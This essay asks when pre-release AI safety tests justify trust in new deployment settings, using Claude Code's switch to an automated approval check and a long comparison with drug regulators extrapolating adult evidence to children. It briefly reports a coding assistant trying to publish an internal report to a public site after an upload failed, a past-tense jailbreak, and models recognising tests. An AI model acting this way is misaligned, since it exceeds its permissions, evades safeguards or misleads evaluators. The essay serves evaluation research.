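# When can safety evidence from tested settings justify trust in untested deployment settings?

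## Why must safety evidence be stretched beyond the settings that were tested?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can base most of their safety claims only on tests run before release. After release, people make other requests of a system and often connect it to other tools. So anyone who claims the system is safe in use is also arguing, often implicitly, that the use resembles the tests. Drug regulators face the same problem when a company has tested a medicine in adults and doctors want to give it to children.

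Claude Code, for example, is a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer to make the changes the programmer describes. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That was cautious, but it meant that nobody could start a large job and walk away. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that an automated check reviews each action in the person's place. The check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest, so the assistant can work for hours.

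A company might have a year of records from the older arrangement, with hardly any accidents, and managers who want to leave the assistant running without approvals. The managers don't know how much the approvals contributed to that record. If the programmers read each command and stopped the bad ones, they are partly responsible for the low number of accidents, but if they clicked "yes" out of habit, removing the approvals may change little.

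Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence that users approve requests out of habit. Users approved 97% of the requests. When a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures favour the new default, but they come from the company that sells the product. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so applying even these results to programmers' real work requires extrapolation.

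### What developers test, and why they can't test everything

The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The same model can therefore be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another. Deployment means putting a system into operational use.

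An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a system, before or after deployment. Many evaluations measure what a system can do, such as whether it can find a security hole in a program. An alignment evaluation tests whether the system behaves as its developers and users intend. Good alignment results are harder to extend to a new setting than evidence that a model has an ability. A model that has found a security hole once keeps that ability wherever it runs, but one that has behaved well a thousand times may still behave badly in circumstances those cases didn't cover.

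An agent can be deployed in a great many different circumstances. With twenty permissions that can each be on or off, it has more than a million possible configurations, even before counting differences in users and tasks. Even small differences can matter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how researchers got past the safety training of some models by putting a harmful request into the past tense. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that considering only the situations that matter for safety hardly narrows the field, because these include every situation in which people might realistically deploy the agent and it could cause harm.

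The deployment setting can also change after release, sometimes without any decision by the developer. Anthropic found that, before the default changed, newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. A safety test that assumed a person was approving the model's actions would have matched these users' sessions less closely as they gained experience.

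### Sampling and extrapolation

Even when a system does well in testing, the testers may have looked at too few cases, or at cases that don't represent the deployment setting.

The first doubt is about sampling, and statisticians know how to handle it. If a system fails in 1% of cases, the chance that it passes 299 independent tests in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So a tester who rejects a failure rate of 1% or more after 299 straight passes will wrongly clear such a system less than 5% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this figure to argue, against people who dismiss safety tests, that a few hundred cases are real evidence about common failures. Rare failures take more tests to rule out, and rejecting a rate of one in 100,000 by the same standard requires about 300,000 passes without a failure.

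Even a large test can be too small to measure rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model to see how it would have answered. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In principle, testing more cases would give more precise estimates.

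Collecting more cases in the same setting doesn't resolve the other doubt, which is whether the results hold in a different setting. The managers with their year of records could collect ten million approved commands and know the accident rate under approval to several decimal places, but they would still have no observations of the assistant working alone. The tested setting is the users, tasks, tools and oversight under which the evidence was collected, and the target setting is the one in which someone now wants to use the system. Extrapolation means drawing a conclusion about the target setting from evidence collected in the tested one. It needs a similarity argument, which states reasons to think the two settings are alike in whatever determines the outcome.

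Kaur similarly separates sample size from two requirements that concern extrapolation. The test inputs must represent those of deployment, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the system rather than an ability to pass these particular tests. An evaluation can have a very large sample and meet neither requirement.

### The failure rate as mix times rate

A short formula makes it easier to see where an extrapolation can go wrong. Divide everything that happens in a setting into kinds of situation, so that each case belongs to exactly one kind. Then

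F = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

Here F is the overall failure rate in that setting. Each w is the share of use that falls into one kind of situation, and each r is the failure rate in that kind of situation. The w's add up to 1 and together make up the mix.

Reliability engineers have long accounted for how a system will be used. They call a description of how people will operate a piece of software its operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes this profile in its estimates because reliability depends on what users do. A system's failure rate is therefore specific to the setting in which it is used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a detector for people on railway tracks. If an engineer states that it detects 99.9999%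 of them, the figure refers to people in the expected operating environment. If the detector is moved to a line with different weather and sightlines, the engineer has to justify the figure again.

The coding assistant now handles both routine edits, which change files that anyone can restore, and destructive commands, which delete or overwrite data. A failure is a harmful action that takes effect. All the numbers here are invented.

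| Setting | Routine edits | Destructive commands | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, with a person approving | 9,000 tasks at 0.1% = 9 | 1,000 tasks at 2% = 20 | 29 |
| Target, only the mix differs | 6,000 tasks at 0.1% = 6 | 4,000 tasks at 2% = 80 | 86 |
| Target, mix and rate both differ | 6,000 tasks at 0.1% = 6 | 4,000 tasks at 10% = 400 | 406 |

In the second row, the failure rate triples because people give the assistant more dangerous work, even though it is no worse at any task. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the same effect in robots, where a longer route or a new season changes the mix of conditions a robot encounters but not its success rate in each one. The paper measures this shift as half the sum of the absolute changes in each condition's share, which gives 0.3 for the assistant on a scale from 0 to 1.

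A developer can correct a forecast that fails in this way by reweighting, which means multiplying the rate already measured for each kind by its new share. This gives 86 without another test. But reweighting requires knowing the new shares, which the developer can only guess before release. OpenAI warns that past traffic may not match what people do with a more capable model or after the release of a new tool.

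The third row shows a worse problem. Suppose the people approving commands had been stopping four out of every five harmful ones, a far higher share than the paid testers caught. Without them, destructive commands go wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%. An analyst who reweights the old results forecasts 86 failures, but the true number is 406. Reweighting can't reveal the 10% rate because the old results were all collected with approvals in place. Someone has to observe the assistant without the approvals, or have a good reason to think the rate stays the same. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, between a change in a system's inputs and a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes.

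A forecast can also fail because the target setting contains a kind of situation that the tests never included. Anthropic reports an example from its own offices. An upload to an internal drive failed, and the assistant then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked it. A test suite in which every upload succeeds has no such cases, so there is no r for them to put into the formula. If such obstacles make up 5% of use in the target setting, and the other kinds keep their old rates and the proportions of the second row, the known kinds contribute about 82 failures per 10,000 tasks and the new kind contributes between 0 and 500. The forecast is then a range from 0.8% to 5.8%, which is too wide to be of much use.

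Statistics can give limited help with unforeseen failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to bound the probability that the next output will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions turned up twelve kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is 1.2%. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound, whose guarantee still holds if the developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough. The basic guarantee assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as deployment inputs, and an extension handles differences that the developer knows about. The method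 can therefore bound the chance of undiscovered kinds of failure in a setting that the developer can describe, but not in one whose inputs nobody can describe yet.

A weakness of the formula is that someone has to choose the kinds. "Destructive commands" covers both deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database. If the target setting has more databases, the failure rate for destructive commands rises, but only because the mix within that kind has changed. The forecast could be corrected if the kind were split in two. Finer kinds make extrapolation easier, but they bring back the sampling problem because each kind gets fewer test cases. Ten thousand test cases spread over two kinds leave 5,000 for each. Spread over a thousand kinds, they leave ten, and ten passes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of 25%.

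### New users, new tasks, more autonomy

Developers mostly stretch their evidence in three directions: to new users, to new tasks, and to more autonomy, where the system does more between human checks or has wider permissions. Each can change any part of the formula, but to different degrees. New users ask for different things, which changes the mix. They can also change the rates because, as Bengio and colleagues note, safeguards sometimes fail on requests in languages that were rare in the training data. New tasks are the most likely to create situations that no test included. More autonomy gives people fewer chances to catch errors, so it can worsen the rates directly, even when users and tasks stay the same.

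Regulators of children's medicines have had to make this kind of inference openly, because they usually have far more evidence from adults than from children. Their written criteria say that the disease, the response to treatment and the exposure to the drug must be similar before adult evidence can stand in for evidence from children. Later studies in children have tested some of those judgements. Arguments about AI systems rarely come with written criteria or a record of how earlier judgements held up.

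Medicine also shows how easily people confuse a trial that is too small with one that leaves out the people at risk. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960 in children exposed to it in the womb. A trial ten times as large would still have missed these injuries if it had enrolled only adults who were not pregnant. Kaur cites thalidomide as a case of trials too small to detect harm, but size explains only part of the failure.

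The comparison understates the AI developer's problem, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. A child's liver breaks down a drug in the same way whether or not a researcher is taking measurements. AI models, according to Bengio and colleagues, have become better at recognizing when they are being tested.

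## How do drug regulators decide that evidence from adults holds for children?

In 1990, the American Academy of Pediatrics surveyed the labels of new drug compounds approved in the United States between 1984 and 1989 and found that 80% had no information about use in children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worried that doctors would either withhold such drugs from children or guess a dose from the child's age or weight. The information was missing partly because of the agency's own rules. Since 1979, they had required controlled trials in children before a label could recommend a drug for children, unless the agency granted a waiver, and it was never clear how to get one. Such trials are hard to run, partly because researchers hesitate to give sick children a placebo.

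*Specific Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (1994) gave the FDA another way to approve a drug for children. The agency may rely on trials in adults if it concludes that the course of the disease and the drug's effects, "both beneficial and adverse", are sufficiently similar in the two groups. The company must usually add pharmacokinetic data from children, which describe how the body absorbs, distributes and clears the drug, so that the agency can set a dose. The rule reflected a change of view. The FDA explained in a 1997 proposal that regulators had once treated children as a population entirely distinct from adults, but that most drugs had turned out to behave similarly across age groups, apart from variations such as those in pharmacokinetics.

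One commenter on the draft rule objected that extrapolating psychiatric drugs to children could be dangerous because the exact mechanism of many of them was unknown. Trials had already raised doubts about whether tricyclics, an older class of antidepressants, worked in children. There were also reports of sudden cardiac deaths, a risk that adult data might not have revealed. The FDA agreed that extrapolation is unacceptable in some cases, but the rule contained no test for recognizing them. *Pediatric Extrapolation in FDA Submissions*, by the FDA pharmacologist Gilbert Burckart, recounts the kinds of evidence that the agency listed in 1998 as possible support for a claim of similarity between adults and children: a shared disease mechanism and natural history, similar drug metabolism, a similar relation between drug concentration and response, and experience with the drug or related drugs.

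### The decision tree of 2003

In April 2003 the FDA published a decision tree for children's studies in its guidance *Exposure-Response Relationships*. Exposure is how much of the drug the body encounters, measured as the dose or the concentration in the blood. Response is the drug's effect, which can be anything from a change in a laboratory value to longer survival. The tree has four possible outcomes.

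| What is it reasonable to assume about children and adults? | Studies the company runs in children |
|---|---|
| The disease may progress differently, or the response to treatment may differ | Drug-level studies; trials of safety and efficacy |
| Disease and response are similar, and the same concentration has the same effect | Drug-level studies to find doses that reach adult levels; safety trials |
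| Disease and response are similar, the same concentration may have a different effect, but some measurement can predict the benefit | Studies relating drug level to that measurement; drug-level studies to reach the right concentration; safety trials |
| As in the row above, but no such measurement exists | Drug-level studies; trials of safety and efficacy |

Stomach acidity is one measurement that can predict a benefit. Fleming, Garnett and colleagues (2022) report in *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* that the acid-reducing drug esomeprazole affected stomach acidity similarly in children and adults at the same exposure. The FDA could therefore approve the drug for reflux disease in children who could not take part in the kind of assessment used in the adult trials.

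The tree made the 1994 rule much easier to apply, because each answer led to a particular set of studies. Its weakness was that it allowed only yes-or-no answers. The agency revised the tree in a 2014 draft, which, according to *Useful pharmacodynamic endpoints in children*, sets out when full or partial extrapolation is possible.

### Disease, pharmacology and response

A guideline called E11A sets out the current method. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical standards, adopted it in August 2024. The US version, FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), came out that December, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) put its version, EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), into effect in January 2025. In the United States the guideline is a recommendation, and a company may propose another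 approach that satisfies the law.

E11A calls adults the reference population and children the target population, which correspond to the tested setting and the target setting. Its three headings are disease, drug pharmacology and response to treatment. The disease and response headings cover the questions at the top of the 2003 tree. Pharmacology covers how the body handles the drug, which determines exposure, and how the drug acts on the body. The tree's question about concentration and response therefore belongs partly under pharmacology and partly under response.

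Regulators compare the disease's causes and biological mechanism in adults and children, the criteria doctors use to diagnose it, and its course, including its course without treatment if possible. The disease doesn't have to be identical in both groups. Many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, so adult evidence about heart failure in general doesn't carry over to children. But one form, dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both, and EMA gives it as an example of a subgroup for which extrapolation is possible.

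When the FDA approved a new heart failure drug for adults in 2015, it still considered the disease different in children, so it waived the requirement to study them. In 2017, specialists at an FDA workshop judged the dilated form to be similar enough in children and adults. Fleming and colleagues, who include staff of the FDA and of the drug's manufacturer, supported this judgment by comparing 127 children with a group of adults aged 40 or younger. The disease worsened at a similar pace in both groups, but the comparison was rough. Worsening in adults meant a hospital stay for heart failure or death from heart disease, while in children it also included events such as joining the waiting list for a transplant.

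Regulators can rarely observe a serious disease without treatment, but trials with a placebo group come close. Yao (2020), in *Pediatric Extrapolation*, describes how FDA researchers used such groups to compare schizophrenia in adults and adolescents. They collected placebo results from 34 trials with 3,733 adults and seven trials with 579 younger patients. A model that combined the adults' symptom scores with the adolescents' dropout rates showed similar changes over time in both groups. The comparison assumes that patients on placebo show the natural course of the illness after an acute episode, although being in a trial may affect how they feel or how doctors rate them.

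A drug can behave differently in children and adults even when the disease is the same. A child's weight, immature liver and kidneys, or other medicines can change how much of the drug reaches the blood and how long it stays there. The tissue the drug acts on may be more or less sensitive than in adults. The drug may also affect other parts of the body in ways that matter more at one age than another.

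To judge whether children will respond to a drug as adults do, a company reviews how both groups have responded to it, to others in its class and to other treatments for the same disease. It also has to consider whether the drug's target exists yet at the child's age. In EMA's example, a receptor is absent for the first six months of life, so a drug that acts only on that receptor can't work in an infant that young, even one with the same disease as an adult and the same amount of drug in the blood.

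Small studies make it easy to mistake a lack of information for similarity between children and adults. Suppose a drug helps 60% of adults and 7 of 15 children. The 95% confidence interval for the children runs from about 21% to 73%, which includes the adult figure but also includes 25%. EMA therefore warns against inferring similarity from overlapping intervals alone, and asks companies to consider how precise the estimates are and how far apart they are.

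### Exposure matching

Doctors can change a child's dose, but not the child's disease or receptors. Exposure matching means choosing a dose that brings the drug level in the child's body into the range shown to work in adults. E11A allows extrapolation on this basis when there is strong evidence that the disease is similar in adults and children and that the same exposure will produce a similar response. Its examples include infectious diseases and partial-onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. Mezher (2019) reports in *FDA Offers Advice on Extrapolating Efficacy of Seizure Drugs* that the FDA accepted adult evidence for children with partial-onset seizures from the age of two, but not for other kinds of seizure.

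The company first uses adult data to choose a measure of exposure and a target range. It then uses a model to predict a dose for children, gives that dose to a few of them and measures the drug in their blood. If the levels miss the range, the company can use the model to work out a better dose, sometimes without taking more samples.

An example with invented numbers shows why the model is necessary. Suppose an adult weighing 70 kg takes 100 mg. Scaling the dose by weight would give a 20 kg child about 29 mg. But children beyond infancy usually clear a drug faster relative to their weight than adults do. Pharmacologists often assume that clearance, the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug per hour, rises with body weight to the power of 0.75. The child's clearance is then (20/70)^0.75, or about 39% of the adult's. Total exposure is the absorbed dose divided by clearance, so the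 child needs about 39 mg to match the adult's exposure. Newborns need a further correction because their organs are still maturing.

The same example shows why one measure of exposure may not be enough. The 39 mg dose gives the child the same total exposure as the adult but 37% more drug per kilogram. If the drug spreads through the body in proportion to weight, the peak level just after a single dose will also be about 37% higher. Total exposure, the area under the curve of concentration over time, often tracks the benefit of long-term treatment. According to the FDA's 2003 guidance, peak levels can be associated with adverse events in particular. A dose that matches adults' total exposure may therefore give children a similar benefit but a higher risk of adverse events.

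E11A asks companies to specify the measure, the target range and the criteria for a match in advance. The result can depend on the range chosen, as in the data Yao presents on a lupus drug. In ten children aged 5 to 11, the average peak level was 305 micrograms per millilitre, against 311 in adults. Their average total exposure was about 9% below the adult figure, but with so few children the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 29% below to 18% above it. That interval would fail the 80–125% limits that regulators use when comparing two versions of the same medicine, but it could pass wider ones, so a company that set its limits after seeing the data could choose limits that the data met.

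The EMA rejects a single set of limits for all drugs, because a deviation that is harmless with one drug may be dangerous with another. It also recommends looking at the spread between individuals, because the children's average can equal the adult average even if half the children have far too little drug in their blood and the other half far too much. In practice, companies have often not set limits in advance. Burckart found predefined acceptance criteria in only 8% of exposure-matching trials.

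Matching levels in the blood is also of little use when those levels don't predict the effect, as with many drugs that act locally. Commenters made this point about inhaled drugs in 1994, and the FDA responded by relaxing its demand for pharmacokinetic data. E11A permits exposure matching without proof, even in adults, that more drug produces more effect, since giving children deliberately weak doses to find out may be unethical. The company then relies on the expectation that the same blood level will have the same effect in children as in adults. *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* (2026) cautions that this expectation can fail where receptors or the biology of the disease change with age.

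### From yes or no to a matter of degree

E11A replaces the categories of full, partial and no extrapolation with a continuum of similarity between adults and children, and the studies a company runs depend on what remains uncertain. Two drugs might both have counted as "partial" under the old scheme, one because nobody knew the right dose for children and the other because nobody knew whether children had the same disease as adults. Measuring drug levels in children's blood could settle the question of dose but would reveal little about whether the disease is the same.

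Yao, who headed the FDA's division of pediatric and maternal health, ranked the possible studies by how much confidence they require that children are similar to adults. If confidence is high, a company may need to study only drug levels and safety at a single dose. If it is lower, the company may need to test several doses or measure a biological marker of the drug's effect. If there is little confidence, the company needs to run one or more controlled trials of efficacy. About 60% of children's programmes required at least one controlled efficacy trial, so adult evidence usually reduced the testing needed in children but did not replace it.

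The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, commented that the draft's plan still seemed to sort drugs into full, partial and no extrapolation, and asked for examples of how a continuum would lead to different studies (BIO, 2022). The objection has some merit, since a company must still choose one design. But under E11A, the company has to justify that choice by naming the uncertainty the study will address.

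The company first writes an extrapolation concept, which describes how adults and children are similar and different, how strong the evidence for this is, and what assumptions and gaps remain. Expert opinion is generally not enough without an assessment of the evidence behind it. The company then writes an extrapolation plan, which lists the studies that will check the assumptions and fill the gaps. For example, if adults and children appear to have the same disease but nobody knows how quickly infants clear the drug, the plan should include measurements of drug levels in infants.

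The company uses the results to update the concept. New evidence can strengthen the case for similarity, as it did for heart failure, or weaken it, and the company can revise the plan without starting again. If children in the study respond differently from adults, the company may have to rely less on the adult data. In rare cases, where the existing clinical information is robust, the company may not have to collect any new data from children.

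### Bridging biomarkers and adolescents

Sometimes researchers can't measure the same benefit in children as in adults. Adult trials of drugs for some heart and lung diseases measure how far a patient walks in six minutes, but children too young to walk can't take this test. A trial that counts deaths may need more children than have the disease. A company can then look for a bridging biomarker, a biological measurement that correlates with the clinical benefit in both adults and children.

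A drug can improve a biomarker without helping the patient, so a correlation between the biomarker and clinical outcomes isn't enough. Fleming and colleagues propose five conditions. The disease must have closely related biology in adults and children, and the drug must already be safe and effective in adults. The biomarker must capture the main pathway by which the disease harms patients, and the drug must have no important effects that the biomarker misses. In adults, the size of the drug's effect on the biomarker must be consistent with the size of its clinical benefit.

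They illustrate this with the heart failure drug from 2015 and a biomarker called NT-proBNP, a protein fragment in the blood that doctors use to judge how severe the disease is. In one group of adults, the rate of hospital stays for heart failure or deaths from heart disease was 0.81 times as high on the new drug as on an older one. After the researchers adjusted for the change in the biomarker, the ratio rose to 0.96, close to no difference. They concluded that the biomarker explained about 82% of the benefit. But the confidence interval runs from 1% to 164%, so this figure is much weaker support than it appears.

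In the children's trial, the new drug had no statistically significant advantage over the older one on the biomarker. The FDA still accepted the biomarker as a bridge, partly because it had changed by a similar amount in children and adults. Yao acknowledges that nobody knew how the older drug affects the biomarker in children. That makes it harder to tell how much of the change was due to the new drug.

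Evidence from adolescents can also help a company extend adult findings to younger children. Adolescents' bodies generally handle drugs much as adults' do, though those who weigh less may need a different dose. When the disease and the response to treatment are similar enough in adolescents and adults, EMA strongly recommends including adolescents in the adult trial or running a parallel trial for them. This gives adolescents access to a new drug sooner.

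But the company then needs a second argument, that younger children resemble adolescents in the relevant ways. A drug that works in a fifteen-year-old may fail in an infant who lacks the receptor it acts on. The argument is especially hard to make for newborns. In a draft guidance on developing drugs for children, the FDA describes the ability to apply evidence from older patients to newborns as "extremely limited", because newborns' physiology can differ considerably and some disorders occur only in them.

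### Safety evidence carries over less readily

All of these criteria developed around efficacy, meaning whether a drug works. The 1994 rule also required similar adverse effects, but it allowed only efficacy data to be extrapolated. Every outcome in the 2003 tree includes a study of safety in children, even when the company doesn't have to show again that the drug works. One of Burckart's slides is headed "Pediatric Safety is Not Extrapolated", and in 2020 Yao was still telling companies that safety couldn't be fully extrapolated.

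The FDA's policy on schizophrenia shows the difference in practice. Since January 2020, companies have not needed an efficacy trial in patients aged 13 to 17 for atypical antipsychotics (the newer class) that are approved for adults. An analysis of drug levels that identifies a suitable dose is enough, but the company must still run a long-term safety study in that age group. So the agency eventually extrapolated the benefits of some psychiatric drugs, whose mechanisms had worried the commenter in 1994, but not their risks.

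The difference is justified because a company showing that a drug works has to establish only one expected effect, usually through a mechanism it has already studied. Harm can come through any mechanism, including one that operates only in children. Corticosteroids, for example, can slow growth in children who haven't reached puberty. As with thalidomide, a larger trial in adults wouldn't reveal this harm, because adults have stopped growing. The FDA's draft guidance lists behaviour, cognition and growth as areas where adult experience may fail to predict harm, and describes safety data from children as "almost always needed".

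The small studies that extrapolation makes possible are also poor at detecting harm. Fifty children may be enough to check whether a dose produces the right blood levels, but if a serious side effect affects one child in a hundred, there is about a 60% chance that none of the fifty will have it. When a study of that size replaces a large efficacy trial, far fewer children are observed for side effects.

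EMA notes that regulators generally considered extrapolating safety unacceptable in the past, but that their understanding has since evolved. Under E11A, a company may use safety data from adults or other groups of children to decide what it still needs to find out and how many children it must study. It should compare those groups with the children who will take the drug on expected exposure, length of treatment and use of other medicines. If the data already collected from children while extrapolating efficacy are enough to answer the relevant safety questions, the company may not need to collect more before approval.

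Regulators may still ask for more safety data when a drug is the first of a new class, because there is no experience with similar drugs. They may also ask when the drug has a known age-related risk, or when adults had serious side effects that would matter especially in children. Another reason is a narrow margin between the effective and toxic doses, because even a small error in predicting a child's exposure could then cause harm. If the margin is wide, it may be acceptable to aim for higher exposure than in adults.

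EMA discourages companies from choosing an arbitrary number of children to study and asks them to justify the number from what is known about the drug. Some effects, such as those on growth, take years to appear, so a company may have to keep collecting safety data after the drug is on the market.

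## How often has this reasoning been right in medicine?

Nobody can give a single success rate for extrapolating from adults to children, because regulators allow it partly to avoid the trials that would measure one. When the FDA accepts adult evidence that a drug works and asks only for drug levels and safety data in children, usually nobody runs a controlled trial in children afterwards to check whether the drug works for them. The evidence therefore consists of indirect measures, such as approvals, and a few groups of drugs that companies tested in both adults and children.

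### What approvals can show

*Extrapolation of adult data and other data in pediatric drug-development programs* (2011) reviewed 370 studies in children that companies submitted to the FDA between 1998 and 2008, covering 166 drug products. The FDA extrapolated efficacy for 137 of the products (82.5%). Of those 137, 61% gained a new FDA-approved use in children or an extension to a new age group, compared with 34% of the 29 products without extrapolation.

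The two groups of drugs were different from the start, so the gap may not show that extrapolation works. The FDA extrapolates when it already has reason to think a drug will work similarly in children, so the easier cases end up in the first group. Ten of the 29 products in the other group were cancer drugs, which companies tested in stages and abandoned if patients didn't respond.

Approval is also a decision by the FDA, and extrapolation reduces the evidence the agency needs to make it. A drug can therefore be approved without an efficacy trial that it might have failed. Burckart breaks down the same 166 products by the data the FDA asked companies to collect in children.

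| Evidence from children | Products | Gained a new or wider indication |
|---|---|---|
| Drug levels and safety | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Safety only | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Drug's effect at different levels, or on a biological measurement, plus safety | 26 | 19 (73%) |
| One efficacy trial, not necessarily controlled or large enough to be conclusive | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| One full-sized controlled efficacy trial | 67 | 35 (52%) |
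| Two full-sized controlled efficacy trials | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Cancer drugs tested in stages | 10 | 3 (30%) |

Apart from the products that needed only safety data, the approval rate mostly falls as the FDA asks for more evidence. The 67 products with one full-sized trial come closest to a test of the agency's judgment. For these products, the FDA thought the adult evidence relevant enough to drop one of the usual two trials, but it still checked whether the drug worked in children. About half of them gained an indication. Even this figure isn't an accuracy rate, because a trial can fail if the dose was wrong or too few children took part.

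The FDA also changed its approach to extrapolation for 13 of the 67 medical uses in the review (19%) within about a decade. Such a change may mean the agency had been too cautious or too trusting, and it isn't necessarily an admission of error. The changes do show that judgments of similarity were often provisional.

The agency has since moved away from partial extrapolation, in which it accepts some adult evidence but still wants confirmation in children that the drug works. It used partial extrapolation for 68% of products between 1998 and 2008. According to *Pediatric Efficacy Extrapolation in Drug Development* (2023), the share was 29% in 2009–2014 and 23% in 2015–2020. Between those two later periods, complete extrapolation rose from 34% to 51%, and no extrapolation fell from 37% to 26%. The 2015–2020 figures cover only drugs whose labels gained information about children, so they aren't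 strictly comparable with the pre-2009 figure. In *Change in Pediatric Extrapolation of Efficacy from Adults*, Nguyen and Burckart also found a shift from partial extrapolation to both complete extrapolation and no extrapolation.

*Extrapolation used in more than half of pediatric drug labeling changes* (Schneider, 2023) reports very different counts. Of 265 products with label changes between January 2015 and July 2021, it classified 64 as full extrapolation and 105 as partial, so partial was still more common. The two teams covered somewhat different products, but a disagreement this large suggests that they also used different criteria to separate full from partial extrapolation.

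A more direct check is to compare the results of adult and children's trials of the same treatment. These comparisons have found similar benefits on average, but usually with too few children to rule out a large difference for any one treatment. The evidence on harm is weaker. *Safety of Medical Interventions in Children Versus Adults* (Lathyris, Panagiotou and Baltogianni, 2014) reports 165 such comparisons, of which 12 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight. But the treatment's estimated effect on the harm differed at least twofold between children and adults in 36% of the comparisons, and the data could rule out a twofold difference in only 18%. For most harms, then, the trials can't show whether extrapolating from adults to children would have been right.

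### Seizure drugs

The best-documented success is in partial-onset seizures. Yao explains that for years the FDA accepted adult evidence for patients over 12 but required at least one controlled trial in children aged 4 to 12. Companies eventually ran enough of these trials for the agency to ask whether it still needed them.

*Full Extrapolation of Efficacy from Adults to Children of Antiepileptic Drugs* (Men, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2016) analysed 26 placebo-controlled trials of eight drugs in more than 6,000 patients, 1,400 of them children. Patients stayed on their existing seizure medicines and added either the new drug or a placebo. The paper measured response as the percentage change in seizures per 28 days.

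After subtracting the improvement on placebo, the researchers checked whether the approved doses reduced seizures by a similar amount in adults and in children aged four and over. They also compared the drug levels that those doses produced in the two groups, and looked for differences between younger and older children. They then plotted the response against the drug level and fitted a model to the adults' and children's results. For any given drug, they used the same measure of drug level for adults and children, either the average level or the lowest level between doses (Mehrotra, 2016, *Quantitative Analysis to Support Full Extrapolation of Efficacy in Children*).

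Exposure matching can give a misleading answer if the slope of this curve differs between adults and children. Suppose that doubling a drug's level in the blood reduces adults' seizures by another 15 percentage points, but children's by only five. A child with an adult's drug level would then get less benefit than an adult. Men and colleagues found similar slopes in adults and children, as well as similar drug levels and responses at the approved doses.

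The eight drugs act in different ways. Some block sodium channels in nerve cells, for instance, while another blocks a receptor for the chemical messenger glutamate. If children and adults respond alike to all eight, they will probably respond alike to a ninth, even one with a new mechanism. This reasoning allowed the FDA to draw a conclusion about future drugs as well as the eight in the analysis.

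But the choice of drugs favoured that conclusion. All eight were already approved for both adults and children, so a drug that worked in adults and failed in children couldn't have been among them. Three of the eight were approved only from age 10 or 12, so their approved doses are little help in judging how a five-year-old would respond.

Trials of epilepsy drugs provide similar evidence. *Efficacy of antiepileptic drugs in adults predicts efficacy in children* (2012) reviewed 30 trials and found consistent effects for five drugs in adults and in children aged 2 to 18. After subtracting the placebo effect, the typical reduction in seizures ranged from 7% to 59% across the adult treatment groups and from 10.5% to 31% across the children's. Ranges this wide can overlap even when a particular drug works better in one group. The drug company UCB Pharma funded the review, according to *Efficacy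 of antiepileptic drugs in adults vs children* (2012).

Pregabalin is a better check because it wasn't one of the eight drugs. It was one of four drugs that the FDA approved by extrapolation in 2017 and 2018 for children aged four and over, according to AAP News' *Extrapolation of adult efficacy data leads to pediatric indications* (2018). Chan and other researchers at Pfizer, which makes pregabalin, later confirmed that the relation between drug level and response was similar in adults and children.

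The FDA lowered the minimum age for extrapolation in steps. The limit was four at first because researchers presumed that the disease was different in younger children, and a draft guidance in February 2018 kept it there. The final version, FDA's *Drugs for Treatment of Partial Onset Seizures* (2019), lowered it to two. The agency now considered the disease similar from that age, and some of the trials had enrolled children that young. In August 2024, FDA's *Drugs for Treatment of Partial Onset Seizures* (2024) lowered the limit to one month, on the grounds that doctors can readily identify these seizures in infants and that the disease is very similar to that in older patients.

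There was less evidence at each step. Even in 2024, the FDA's analysis of drug level and response covered only children aged four and over. For younger children, the agency relied on similarity of disease and on trials that included some of them. *Treatment of Focal-Onset Seizures in Children*, which uses a newer name for the same seizures, describes efficacy data from approval trials in the youngest children as "nearly absent". The extension to infants is plausible, but it has less support than the original decision had.

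The agency also had to decide how similar two curves must be, and there is no agreed standard. Kalaria (2024), in *Optimizing Pediatric Drug Development in Psychiatry*, notes that guidelines don't define similarity in statistical terms. Kalaria describes a formal test of whether children's response to several drugs fell short of adults' by more than a set margin at three drug levels. The best estimates suggested that it didn't, but they were too uncertain for any drug to pass at all three levels. A regulator who insisted on this test would reject many extrapolations that are probably correct.

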